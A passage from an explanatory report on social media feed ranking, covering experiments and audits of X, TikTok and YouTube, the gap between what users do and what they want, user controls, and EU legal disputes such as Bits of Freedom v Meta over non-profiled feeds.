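| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
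| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every figure in the "switching on" column is statistically significant, and none in the "switching off" column is. The figures compare people by the feed they were assigned, including the roughly 15% who said they did not stick to it.

The effects of switching on the algorithm are meaningful but imprecise. The estimates are based on about 1,200 people, and the 95% confidence interval for policy priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations (p = 0.004), so the result is unlikely to reflect chance findings on a few questions. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved, but the sample was too small to be sure about subgroups.

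The lack of an effect from switching off is harder to attribute to chance, because that comparison involved about 3,760 people. The combined index changed by only 0.02 standard deviations, and its p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, so a reversal as large as the 0.12 rise would have been detected.

Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how polarized their feelings about the parties were. Someone can decide that immigration matters more, or think less of Zelensky, without changing party or liking the other side any less. These attitudes may also be too stable to change much in seven weeks, although Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment that did alter affective polarization by moving hostile posts up or down in X's feed.

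To see what the algorithm had changed, the researchers asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds:

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
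| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |

X's algorithm slightly raised liberal posts' share of all posts and raised conservative posts' share by more. As a share of political posts alone, however, liberal posts fell from about 69% to 66%. Whether the feed amplified liberal posts therefore depends on which share is used. Liberal posts also outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, probably because more than twice as many participants were Democrats as Republicans.

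### Why switching off might change so little

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect persists through the accounts people follow. If the algorithm shows someone posts by a conservative activist and they follow the activist, they will still see the activist's posts in the chronological feed after turning the algorithm off.

Several results fit this explanation. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Those who switched were no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off didn't noticeably change the kinds of accounts they followed.

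The explanation is plausible but not proven. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithmic feed on and then off again, so the researchers inferred the persistence from two different groups. They also randomised feeds, not follows, so the new follows may have accompanied the change in opinion without causing it. The people who started on the chronological feed were unusual. They had rejected the default, and on average they were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't alter the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could make these people respond differently. Many of them had probably used the algorithmic feed before, so the experiment didn't cleanly measure first exposure.

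If the explanation is right, the null results from Facebook and Instagram don't show that ranking had no effect. Guess and colleagues only switched ranking off, for people who had often lived with it for years, and found that three months without it didn't undo any effects it had already had. The explanation would also help account for why quitting a platform sometimes has effects that changing the feed doesn't, because people who quit also lose the accounts they follow. According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment.

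The choice of questions may also explain some of the difference. The Facebook and Instagram studies concentrated on polarization, and X's algorithm didn't change affective polarization either. Polarization measures can miss a shift that everyone shares. If all voters became equally more worried about crime, the distance between the parties would stay the same.

These points make the null result a weaker defence for Meta than it first appeared, but they aren't evidence that Facebook's ranking changed opinions in 2020. Other platforms could settle the matter by turning ranking on for a randomly chosen group of new users, an experiment outsiders can't easily run.

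### Newer audits of X, TikTok and YouTube

For the latest large audit of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition, security or caring for others. They then measured which posts the algorithm favoured among those from accounts each user followed, leaving out recommended posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The algorithm gave more exposure to posts expressing tradition, security and rule-following, and less to posts about caring for others or protecting nature.

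People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the algorithm amplified values that correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15), and the mismatch was much worse for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but Democrats in particular often replied to posts that didn't. A recommender that gives replies much more weight than likes will show people more posts like the ones they angrily rebut. In X's August 2026 configuration, a predicted reply still has ten times the weight of a predicted like. This would explain how a weight chosen by the company could lead the ranking to favour conservative posts without anyone there intending it. It is still only a hypothesis, since the engagement data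 came from just 149 people and nobody has experimentally changed the reply weight.

It would help to explain why Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing parties in 2020, two years before Elon Musk bought the company. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reviews other audits, which have found that X's ranking amplifies low-credibility and toxic content.

TikTok's main feed depends much less on whom people follow, so a chronological baseline would be of little use. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared automated accounts with each other. Each account watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then watched TikTok's recommendations for six days. Over 27 weeks, 323 successful runs produced more than 280,000 recommendations.

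The Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos that matched their politics than the Democratic accounts. The largest difference was in videos attacking the accounts' own party, which made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts and 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts.

The researchers also built 48 models of what TikTok would recommend if it used only public numbers such as likes, comments and followers, and the real skew was substantially larger than these models predicted. Engagement could still be the cause, because TikTok also has private data, such as how long people watch. The Democratic and Republican training videos were not perfectly matched. Eight of the 12 Democratic sources were accounts of elected officials, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators, whose videos TikTok may associate with a different kind of audience.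 The accounts that watched the videos were all new, so the results may not apply to someone who has used TikTok for years.

A more basic limitation of automated accounts is that they can't show how many people follow the paths they record. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) studied YouTube's news section during the 2022 French presidential campaign using accounts with no viewing history. Each account started from a random video, let autoplay choose the next four, and recorded 20 recommendations at every step. This shows where YouTube leads someone who never makes a choice. Earlier fears that YouTube pulled viewers towards extremism weakened somewhat after studies of real users found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, as Milli and colleagues recount.

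Real people also come to a platform with data already collected about them on other websites. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) designed accounts that read articles on news websites, where Google collects data through trackers, before checking YouTube's recommendations. They ran the accounts with tracking either allowed or restricted. An audit whose accounts only watch videos can't detect any influence from this tracking.

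### From one feed to a whole society

An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds doesn't change anyone else's. If a whole country switched to chronological feeds, people would find different posts to share, so even users whose own settings stayed the same would see different posts. The 5.5-point effect on views of the Trump investigations therefore can't be multiplied by the number of X users to estimate the national effect. It was also measured among active users who had initially chosen the chronological feed, and it may well be smaller for people who seldom open the app.

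The experiments capture almost none of the ranking's effect on what creators post. A politician who notices that attacks on opponents get more replies, and therefore more reach, may write more of them. Those posts then appear in chronological feeds too, so comparing chronological and ranked feeds would show little difference even if the ranking had made both nastier. Milli and colleagues say this is one reason the long-term effects could be larger than those they measured, though they add that other researchers have looked for lasting changes in users' beliefs and not found them. Testing whether ranking changes what creators post would require changing the ranking for a whole community and following what its members write for months or years.

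Applying results from one platform to another is also risky. Facebook's ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content than its chronological feed in late 2020, while X's ranked feed in 2023 contained far fewer posts from news organisations than its chronological feed. Both platforms use engagement to rank posts, but they have different users, content and rules around the ranking model.

Results also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that such audits are hard to reproduce and that their findings stay valid only for a short time. Gauthier's experiment ended in September 2023. X released the code of its new Grok-based recommender in January 2026, a month before *Nature* published the study.

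## What users want, and the settings that let them say so

Engagement ranking treats what people do as evidence of what they want. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. A stated preference is one that someone expresses, for example by answering a survey or pressing a "not interested" button. A reflective preference is one they would endorse after weighing it against their longer-term aims. All three can differ in the same person. Someone might watch betting clips until two in the morning, tell a survey that they enjoy sports videos, and wish the next day that the app had never shown them anything about betting.

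Behaviour is weak evidence of what users want, partly because one action can have several causes. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that people may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. Someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness may read about nothing else for two weeks, and the feed may keep recommending articles about the illness even after the results are reassuring.

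Reflective preferences are harder to observe than the other two. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) suggests that platforms ask people directly, predict their survey answers, or rely on actions that take some thought or effort. These are still only evidence of what someone would endorse on reflection, since people can answer surveys carelessly.

### Why more use need not mean more benefit

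A party guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest wishes someone would take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a mathematical model of a person with an impulsive self and a reflective self, who share one feed and see one item after another. Four numbers describe the situation:

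- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is what the reflective self could have gained from doing something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item draws the impulsive self on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The impulsive self reacts first. Once the reflective self has had enough, each further item costs it W and gives it nothing, but it can leave only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. On average:

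items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the part it regrets. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Feed | p | q | Items per visit | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
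| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the person will tolerate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell the last two feeds apart, even though people get twice the original benefit from one and none from the other. If p rises any further, the expected benefit becomes negative, and the reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, stops opening it. The company would see use climb steadily and then collapse.

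The company in this model wants its users to benefit and goes wrong only because it treats their behaviour as a guide to their interests. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that items that are hard to put down aren't always bad for users. If the items that are harder to put down are also more valuable, benefit can rise with use for a while before it falls.

The model shows that use and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do. It also makes a moral judgement by assuming that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. Most people would accept that judgement for someone gambling at two in the morning. It is less obviously right for someone who feels they ought to watch documentaries but gets a lot of harmless pleasure from dog videos.

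### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users, for each tweet they rated, whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, users liked the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations.

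The researchers then used these answers to simulate a feed. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored each one 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. The simulated feed was less angry, partisan, sad and anxious than Twitter's ranking, contained less hostility between political sides and made readers happier.

Almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility, however, came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, so many people apparently don't mind hostility aimed at someone else. The feed was also no better than Twitter's at improving how readers felt about their opponents.

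People's preference for their own political side may be fairly deliberate. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to people's own racial or religious group. If favouring one's own political side were merely a reflex, asking people what they wanted should have reduced it too.

The side effect can be avoided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, they greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more of their own side. That rule uses a judgement about what is good for political life as well as the reader's wishes. The simulation also had only twenty tweets to choose from, far fewer than a platform would have, and the engagement ranking had selected about half of them, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents that readers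 would have welcomed.

### What platforms have learned from surveys

Platforms know more about what users want than they publish. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, with seven large platforms represented. The participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement retains users far better than a chronological feed does, and that adding other signals can improve retention further.

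One such signal is a quality score, which rates an item without regard to who is looking at it. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse by removing some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. The group was more active after a month but less active after two years. Both results fit Kleinberg's model, although other explanations are possible. They suggest that a company that judges changes by two-week experiments will often pick the wrong one.

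The other main signal is a survey about a particular post, such as "Is this post worth your time?" A platform shows the question to a small random sample of people and trains a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would say. Random sampling has an advantage over likes and button clicks, because most of those come from a small minority of users. At the time of the workshop, five of the seven platforms were using such surveys.

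The three posts from earlier show how such a prediction can change a ranking. Suppose the company keeps its weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 5 for a share, and adds 2 times a predicted "worth my time" rating between 0 and 1:

| Post | Score from engagement | Predicted rating | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: friend's photo | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| B: partisan attack | 1.10 | 0.1 | 1.30 |
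| C: local news report | 0.43 | 0.8 | 2.03 |

The order becomes C, A, B, which no positive weights on likes, replies and shares could produce. The company still decides how much the rating counts. With a weight of 1, the order is C, B, A, and with a weight of 0.5, the attack ranks first again.

Predicted ratings are also much less reliable than they appear in the table. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 1 is perfect. They can still be useful when averaged over millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

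Answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. A company that says it is giving people what they asked for may therefore have chosen the question to get that answer. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

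In 2024 there was no clear public evidence that surveys help platforms keep their users. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) has since described a survey measure that predicts next-day return better than engagement or other surveys do. When the researchers used it in ranking on a live platform, retention and measures of content quality improved. Facebook also uses surveys to check whether Reels, its short videos, match people's interests, and Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports significant improvements in recommendations. Still, the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that surveys are far from standard in ranking. The companies that use them mostly judge the results by retention, which is better evidence of a reflective preference than time spent in one sitting. But people may keep returning to a feed that gives them almost nothing, as the table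 for Kleinberg's model shows.

### Settings, from buttons to conversation

Settings let each user state their own preferences, which surveys measure only for a sample. The oldest kind of setting is a button on a single post, such as "not interested". TikTok also has sliders for topics. A reset goes further and clears what the platform has inferred about the user, although Instagram's recommender then starts learning again from what the user does next.

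The newest settings accept requests in ordinary language. In December 2025, Meta launched "Your Algorithm" for Instagram's short videos, where people can add interests to a list or remove them. Meta extended it to the rest of Instagram's recommendations in June 2026 and to Facebook in October 2026. *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Facebook users can describe what they want more or less of, that the software may ask follow-up questions, and that the feed adapts within the same session. On Threads, another Meta platform, people can make requests in a public post that begins "Dear Algo".

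These settings bind the platform to different degrees. X filters out any post that contains a muted word, regardless of predicted engagement. TikTok's topic sliders don't remove a subject completely. Meta combines what people write in "Your Algorithm" with the signals it already has. A "Dear Algo" request lasts three days, and PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta has not disclosed how much weight it gives a request or what happens when two requests conflict.

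### Do the buttons work?

The best early test was Mozilla's randomised experiment on YouTube. Volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "stop recommending" button on videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or did nothing if the volunteer was in the control group. Compared with the control group, "dislike" prevented 12% of unwanted recommendations and "not interested" prevented 11%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*.

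A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), found that "not interested" was the most effective option. But none of the methods it tested significantly reduced unwanted recommendations on the pages where people watch videos. The two studies measured different things, so their results aren't directly comparable, but neither suggests that people can reliably remove a topic from their recommendations.

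TikTok's button seems to do better at first. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, created automated accounts that watched many videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts, so that several accounts with the same past could behave differently from then on. In the first test, which used cooking, the copies scrolled through 200 videos each:

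| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the feed |
| --- | --- |
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "not interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cut the number of cooking videos by 47.5% and pressing the button cut it by 84.4%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no known interests. The accounts that pressed the button had watched the videos first, so the explicit signal outweighed the implicit one. In fifteen further runs across the three topics, pressing the button was more effective than skipping in ten and about equally effective in the other five.

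Some of the accounts then stopped skipping videos or pressing the button, and began to watch the topic again. For accounts that had only skipped videos, the topic returned in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. Pressing the button worked better, but the topic still returned for some of those accounts.

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) reports that the topics came back within minutes after the accounts stopped pressing the button. The experiment didn't show that the button's effect fades that quickly, because the accounts had also gone back to watching the videos. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, argued in the article that a button that doesn't work as labelled is a dark pattern, meaning a design that misleads people. His argument is strongest when a topic returns and the person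 has done nothing to invite it. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a Facebook user with health anxiety who asked for "less of this" more than 100 times and still got distressing medical posts.

### Few people use them

Even an effective control doesn't help users who don't know it exists. Nearly half of the people surveyed for the YouTube audit didn't know about the "not interested" option, and TikTok users have to open the share menu or press and hold the video to reach it. At most of the platforms in Cunningham's workshop, only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making its controls more prominent, but if participation started at a few percent, most users still didn't use them.

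Defaults have a much larger effect. An internal Meta document from 2021, disclosed in a lawsuit, reported on a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people turned the setting on when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. Neither figure measures how many people wanted to see the like counts, since most seem to have kept the default.

Feedback that users rarely give can still improve everyone's feed. People on Facebook use negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When the company trained a model to predict negative reactions and added its predictions to the ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. But organised groups can use the same buttons to bury posts by people they dislike, so platforms have a legitimate reason not to act on every click. Some limit how much one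 person's reports count.

### Helping people say what they want

People find it hard to describe a good feed. They ask for "funny posts" or "important news" and don't foresee the borderline cases. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the "articulation gap" in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. They built a chatbot that interviews people about what a feed is for, which topics belong in it, and what makes a post good or bad. One participant began by asking for unbiased, well-sourced news. After the interview, the description specified news relevant to the United States, a calm tone and a link to the source, and ruled out rumours presented as fact.

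Each of the 400 participants first wrote a description unaided. Half then did the interview, and the other half got written advice covering the same points. The software used posts from the social network Bluesky to build a feed from each of a person's two descriptions, and the person compared the feeds. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on the description they wrote unaided, and 23% had no preference. Those who got written advice were split almost evenly, which suggests that the conversation itself helped. But participants judged 20 posts from each feed in a single paid session, so we don't know whether they would still prefer the interview-based feed a month later. An interviewer that offers examples may also suggest preferences that people didn't already have.

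Another prototype lets people set weights on values such as tradition or caring for others. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that participants could use these controls to get feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from their usual ones. Such controls address the mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found on X, but they could have the same side effect seen in Milli's simulation. Epstein said in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that a similar tool for re-ranking feeds might do little more than echo people's tastes.

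Better tools may also attract more users. Tech and Social Cohesion cites a 2025 study in which people who could type requests to a recommender felt more satisfied and more in control, and takes this as evidence that users aren't apathetic. But the participants had already agreed to try the tool, and attendees at the industry workshop doubted that many people would write full sentences when so few press a button.

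### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Suppose a viewer tells the platform to stop showing partisan attacks, and the company responds by subtracting 1 from the score of each one. With the engagement weights of 1, 10 and 5, post B falls from 1.10 to 0.10 and drops to last place. The viewer still sees an occasional attack elsewhere and can't resist replying. Based on these replies, the model raises its predicted chance of a reply to B from 0.08 to 0.20. B now scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.04 − 1 = 1.30, above the friend's photo at 0.45. The attack is first again, although the viewer never withdrew the instruction and nobody at the company decided to ignore it.

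In Kleinberg's model, the instruction came from the reflective self and the replies from the impulsive one, so the platform should follow the instruction. That is surely right for a recovering gambler who watches one betting video in a weak moment. But sometimes behaviour changes because the person has changed. Someone who blocked cooking videos while on a strict diet may later take up cooking, forget the setting and wonder why the app never shows recipes. In both cases, the platform records the same behaviour, a person watching what they said they didn't want.

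Trattner proposes to settle this by letting people choose between seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. A pause or an exclusion would hold for its stated duration unless the person deliberately changed it, while "show less" could adapt to behaviour. This seems right because the errors it risks are easier to correct. The new cook can lift an exclusion in seconds if the app occasionally shows a reminder of it, but the gambler may lose a month's wages before noticing that one has lapsed.

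A firm exclusion doesn't settle what counts as the topic. Too broad an exclusion of betting could hide news about a betting scandal, and too narrow a one would let through a football podcast full of odds. Trattner suggests that the platform show users how it has interpreted a request and let them correct that interpretation. Firm exclusions would also reduce engagement somewhat, which may be one reason for the company to prefer settings that it can outweigh.

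### What the company has to answer for

If the attack returns to the top of the feed a month later, the company that accepted the viewer's instruction should answer to the viewer for it. Whether the setting also makes clear what the company must answer for depends on what the company promised. A company that promises "No partisan attacks until 1 June" breaks its promise if it shows one before then, but almost any feed is compatible with a promise to weigh the instruction against other signals by an undisclosed amount.

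Even an exact promise leaves the remaining two of the five accountability questions, about information and consequences, unanswered. The viewer can see that the attack came back, but can't tell whether the software misclassified it, the instruction expired or their own replies outweighed the instruction. Kaplan and colleagues had to copy accounts and intercept the app's network traffic to learn what one button did. The setting also gives the viewer no way to demand an explanation or impose a penalty, so they can only press the button again or leave.

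## The right to switch personalised recommendations off

A right to switch personalised recommendations off lets people use a platform without the recommender's predictions about them. When a user presses "not interested", they are asking the recommender to change those predictions, and the company can weigh that request against other signals. But the company must comply when a user exercises a legal right to switch personalisation off. If it doesn't, the user can complain to a regulator or sue.

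The right comes in four versions. They differ mainly in what happens to people who do nothing, and most people do nothing.

| Version | What the company must do | Feed for someone who does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An option | Offer a non-profiled feed somewhere in the app | Profiled |
| A lasting option | Offer it, and keep it on until the user changes it | Profiled |
| A forced choice | Ask each user which feed they want, for example at sign-up | None until they answer, or a fallback if they can dismiss the question |
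| Off by default | Use profiling only after the user asks for it | Non-profiled |

Two Irish opposition legislators proposed the strictest version for video-sharing platforms in *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (Murphy and Coppinger, 2025). A platform could profile adults only after they had opted in and received a plain explanation of how the recommender works. The bill would ban recommenders altogether for users who are under 18 or whose age the platform doesn't know. Some US states have passed off-by-default rules, but only for minors.

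### What replaces the profiled feed

The terms "non-profiled", "chronological" and "neutral" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. In August 2023, for example, when the strictest duties of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply to TikTok, the company let its European users turn personalisation off. Both their For You and Following feeds are then non-profiled, but only the Following feed is chronological. The For You feed shows videos that are popular where they live and around the world.

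Neither a chronological feed nor a popularity feed is neutral. If the viewer in the earlier example follows the friend and the local newspaper but not the author of the partisan attack, a chronological feed shows the photo and the news report, newest first. It leaves out the attack unless someone the viewer follows has shared it. A popularity feed may put the attack first because it gets the most engagement across the town. It will probably never show the friend's photo, which only a few people have seen. Someone who turned personalisation off to avoid partisan attacks could therefore see more of them than before, since a profiled feed can at least adjust to this viewer's dislike of them.

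A neutral feed is hard to define. Ranking by popularity favours majority tastes. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and so would a random draw from all recent posts, which hardly anyone would want to read. A company can truthfully describe a feed as non-profiled or chronological, but anyone who calls a feed neutral has to specify which people or groups it is neutral between.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

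The DSA clearly gives users an option. Whether that option has to last is less clear, and it depends on how three articles fit together:

- Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommenders.
- Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders. If there are several options, users must be able to select and change their preferred one at any time, with a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the place where the ranked items appear.
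- Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. In effect, it bans dark patterns.

None of the articles states that an app must remember the choice. Campaigners who want a lasting option argue for it in steps:

1. Users are entitled to a non-profiled option (Article 38).
2. Article 38 applies in addition to Article 27, so users must be able to select this option easily wherever a recommender is at work.
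3. An app that discards the selection makes people repeat it, which wears them down and impairs their freedom to choose (Article 25).
4. So the selection must last until the user changes it.

The third step is the most open to dispute. Article 25 mentions repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made, but only as a practice on which the European Commission may issue guidelines. Campaigners take this as a sign that legislators objected to the practice. A company could reply that the practice remains lawful until the Commission issues guidelines against it. The wording of Article 27 seems to favour the campaigners, though, because a "preferred option" that people can change at any time would normally stay in place until they change it.

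### Bits of Freedom v Meta

In April 2025, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom and three partners, including the German civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), complained about Facebook and Instagram to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that supervises Meta under the DSA. GFF's *Complaint against Meta Platforms* acknowledges that the DSA does not expressly require a feed not based on profiling that users can set as their default, but derives this requirement from Articles 25 and 27.

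The complainants had tested both apps in February 2024, July 2024 and March 2025. Each app had a chronological feed, but users could not make it the default and had to find it again on every visit, which took more clicks than opening the profiled feed. Between the second and third tests, Meta's only change was to move Facebook's "Feeds" box from the bottom of a menu page to the top. Bits of Freedom adds that people who chose the chronological feed lost direct access to features such as direct messages.

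Meta rejected Bits of Freedom's demands, and talks between them failed. The organisation then sued Meta in the District Court of Amsterdam (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). It used summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases, because the Netherlands was to hold a national election at the end of October.

The court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, the court reasoned that users must act deliberately to select the non-profiled feed. Moving between sections of the app or closing it is not a deliberate decision to return to profiling, so Meta had no basis for treating it as one. Resetting the feed made users repeat the same choice, which the court said "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". The court held that resetting the feed conflicted with Article 27 and was a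 dark pattern under Article 25. It linked users' autonomy to their freedom to gather information, which it considered essential to an election.

The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice last for users in the Netherlands, including after they moved between sections or reopened the app. It also told Meta to put the control directly on the pages where it was missing or hard to find, such as Facebook's home page and the Reels sections of both platforms. If Meta failed to comply, it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

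Meta had argued that any order should expire after the election, when the matter would no longer be urgent, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that if the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to change anything. Meta did obtain an extension to 31 December, so the Dutch voted with the old design still in place.

Meta released the new design on 6 January 2026, six days late. Most Dutch users could now choose between Meta's profiled feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, and the app saved their choice. Meta kept about 4% of users on the old interface until at least mid-March, saying it needed to do so while it fixed bugs.

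Meta appealed, but one working day before the hearing it withdrew all its substantive objections and contested only procedural points, mainly whether the case was urgent and whether the deadline had been too short. The appeal court ruled for Bits of Freedom on 10 March according to Fabbri, or 11 March according to the organisation's own account, published by EDRi as *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026). The court found that a continuing violation of the DSA made the case urgent even though the election was over. It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million because the original maximum had been "an insufficient incentive for compliance".

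Even the doubled maximum of €10 million is less than an hour's revenue for Meta, which took in about $164.5 billion in 2024. Reputation and the prospect of further lawsuits may have mattered more.

In May 2026, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed again, to the Dutch Supreme Court. That court will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't reassess the facts. If Meta wins, it may be able to return Dutch users to the old design, which it still uses elsewhere in the EU. Fabbri thinks a ruling against Meta could become an important precedent across the EU. That may be optimistic, because Meta dropped its substantive objections, so the appeal court didn't have to test the Amsterdam court's reading of Articles 25 and 27, and the Supreme Court may not have to either.

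The case still made Meta defend its conduct before a court that could penalise it, which settings cannot do, and Meta's users got a better control as a result. But Meta never argued that its old controls worked, according to Fabbri, and it told the court that the matter belonged with the Commission and other European regulators. The court changed the interface without Meta ever explaining why it had designed it that way.

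### YouTube's blank home page

YouTube raises a different problem, because its off switch stays off but also disables a major feature. EDRi, a Brussels association of digital rights groups that had joined the complaint against Meta, examined YouTube in February 2026 and complained to the Belgian telecoms regulator the next month. According to EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), the only way to stop recommendations based on profiling is to turn off YouTube History, which lets people find videos they have already watched.

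Switching personalised recommendations off takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app, and none of the screens mentions that a recommender without profiling exists. Afterwards the home page is blank apart from a prompt to turn the history back on, which takes two clicks. Recommendations still appear next to a video while it plays, and EDRi presumes that these do not use profiling.

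EDRi argues that the steps make the option hard to reach, contrary to Article 27, and that the permanent prompt keeps reopening a decision the user has made, contrary to Article 25. It also argues that a home page with no recommendations doesn't provide the option that Article 38 requires for each recommender. Google could respond that it has switched the home page recommender off, as the user wanted, and some people who are trying to watch less would no doubt prefer a blank page.

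The objection to the bundling is harder to answer, because saving a list of watched videos and using it to choose new ones are separate functions. EDRi argues that nothing technical forces Google to combine them. Someone who wants to use their history to find last week's cooking video must currently accept profiling. EDRi suggests that Google separate the two functions and fill the home page with a curated selection of popular videos or the videos other users are watching most. This would be a non-profiled feed like TikTok's and would also tend to favour majority tastes. EDRi cites LinkedIn as a model of a clear control, since its users can choose "Most relevant first" or "Most recent first" at the top of the feed.

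### American bills and an Australian law

In the United States, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which Senator John Thune introduced in 2019 and again in 2021, would have required large platforms to tell people when they used an "opaque algorithm" and to let them switch easily to an "input-transparent" one. An input-transparent algorithm could use a person's data only if they had supplied it for that purpose. A platform could therefore rank posts using someone's search terms or the accounts they follow, but not their browsing history.

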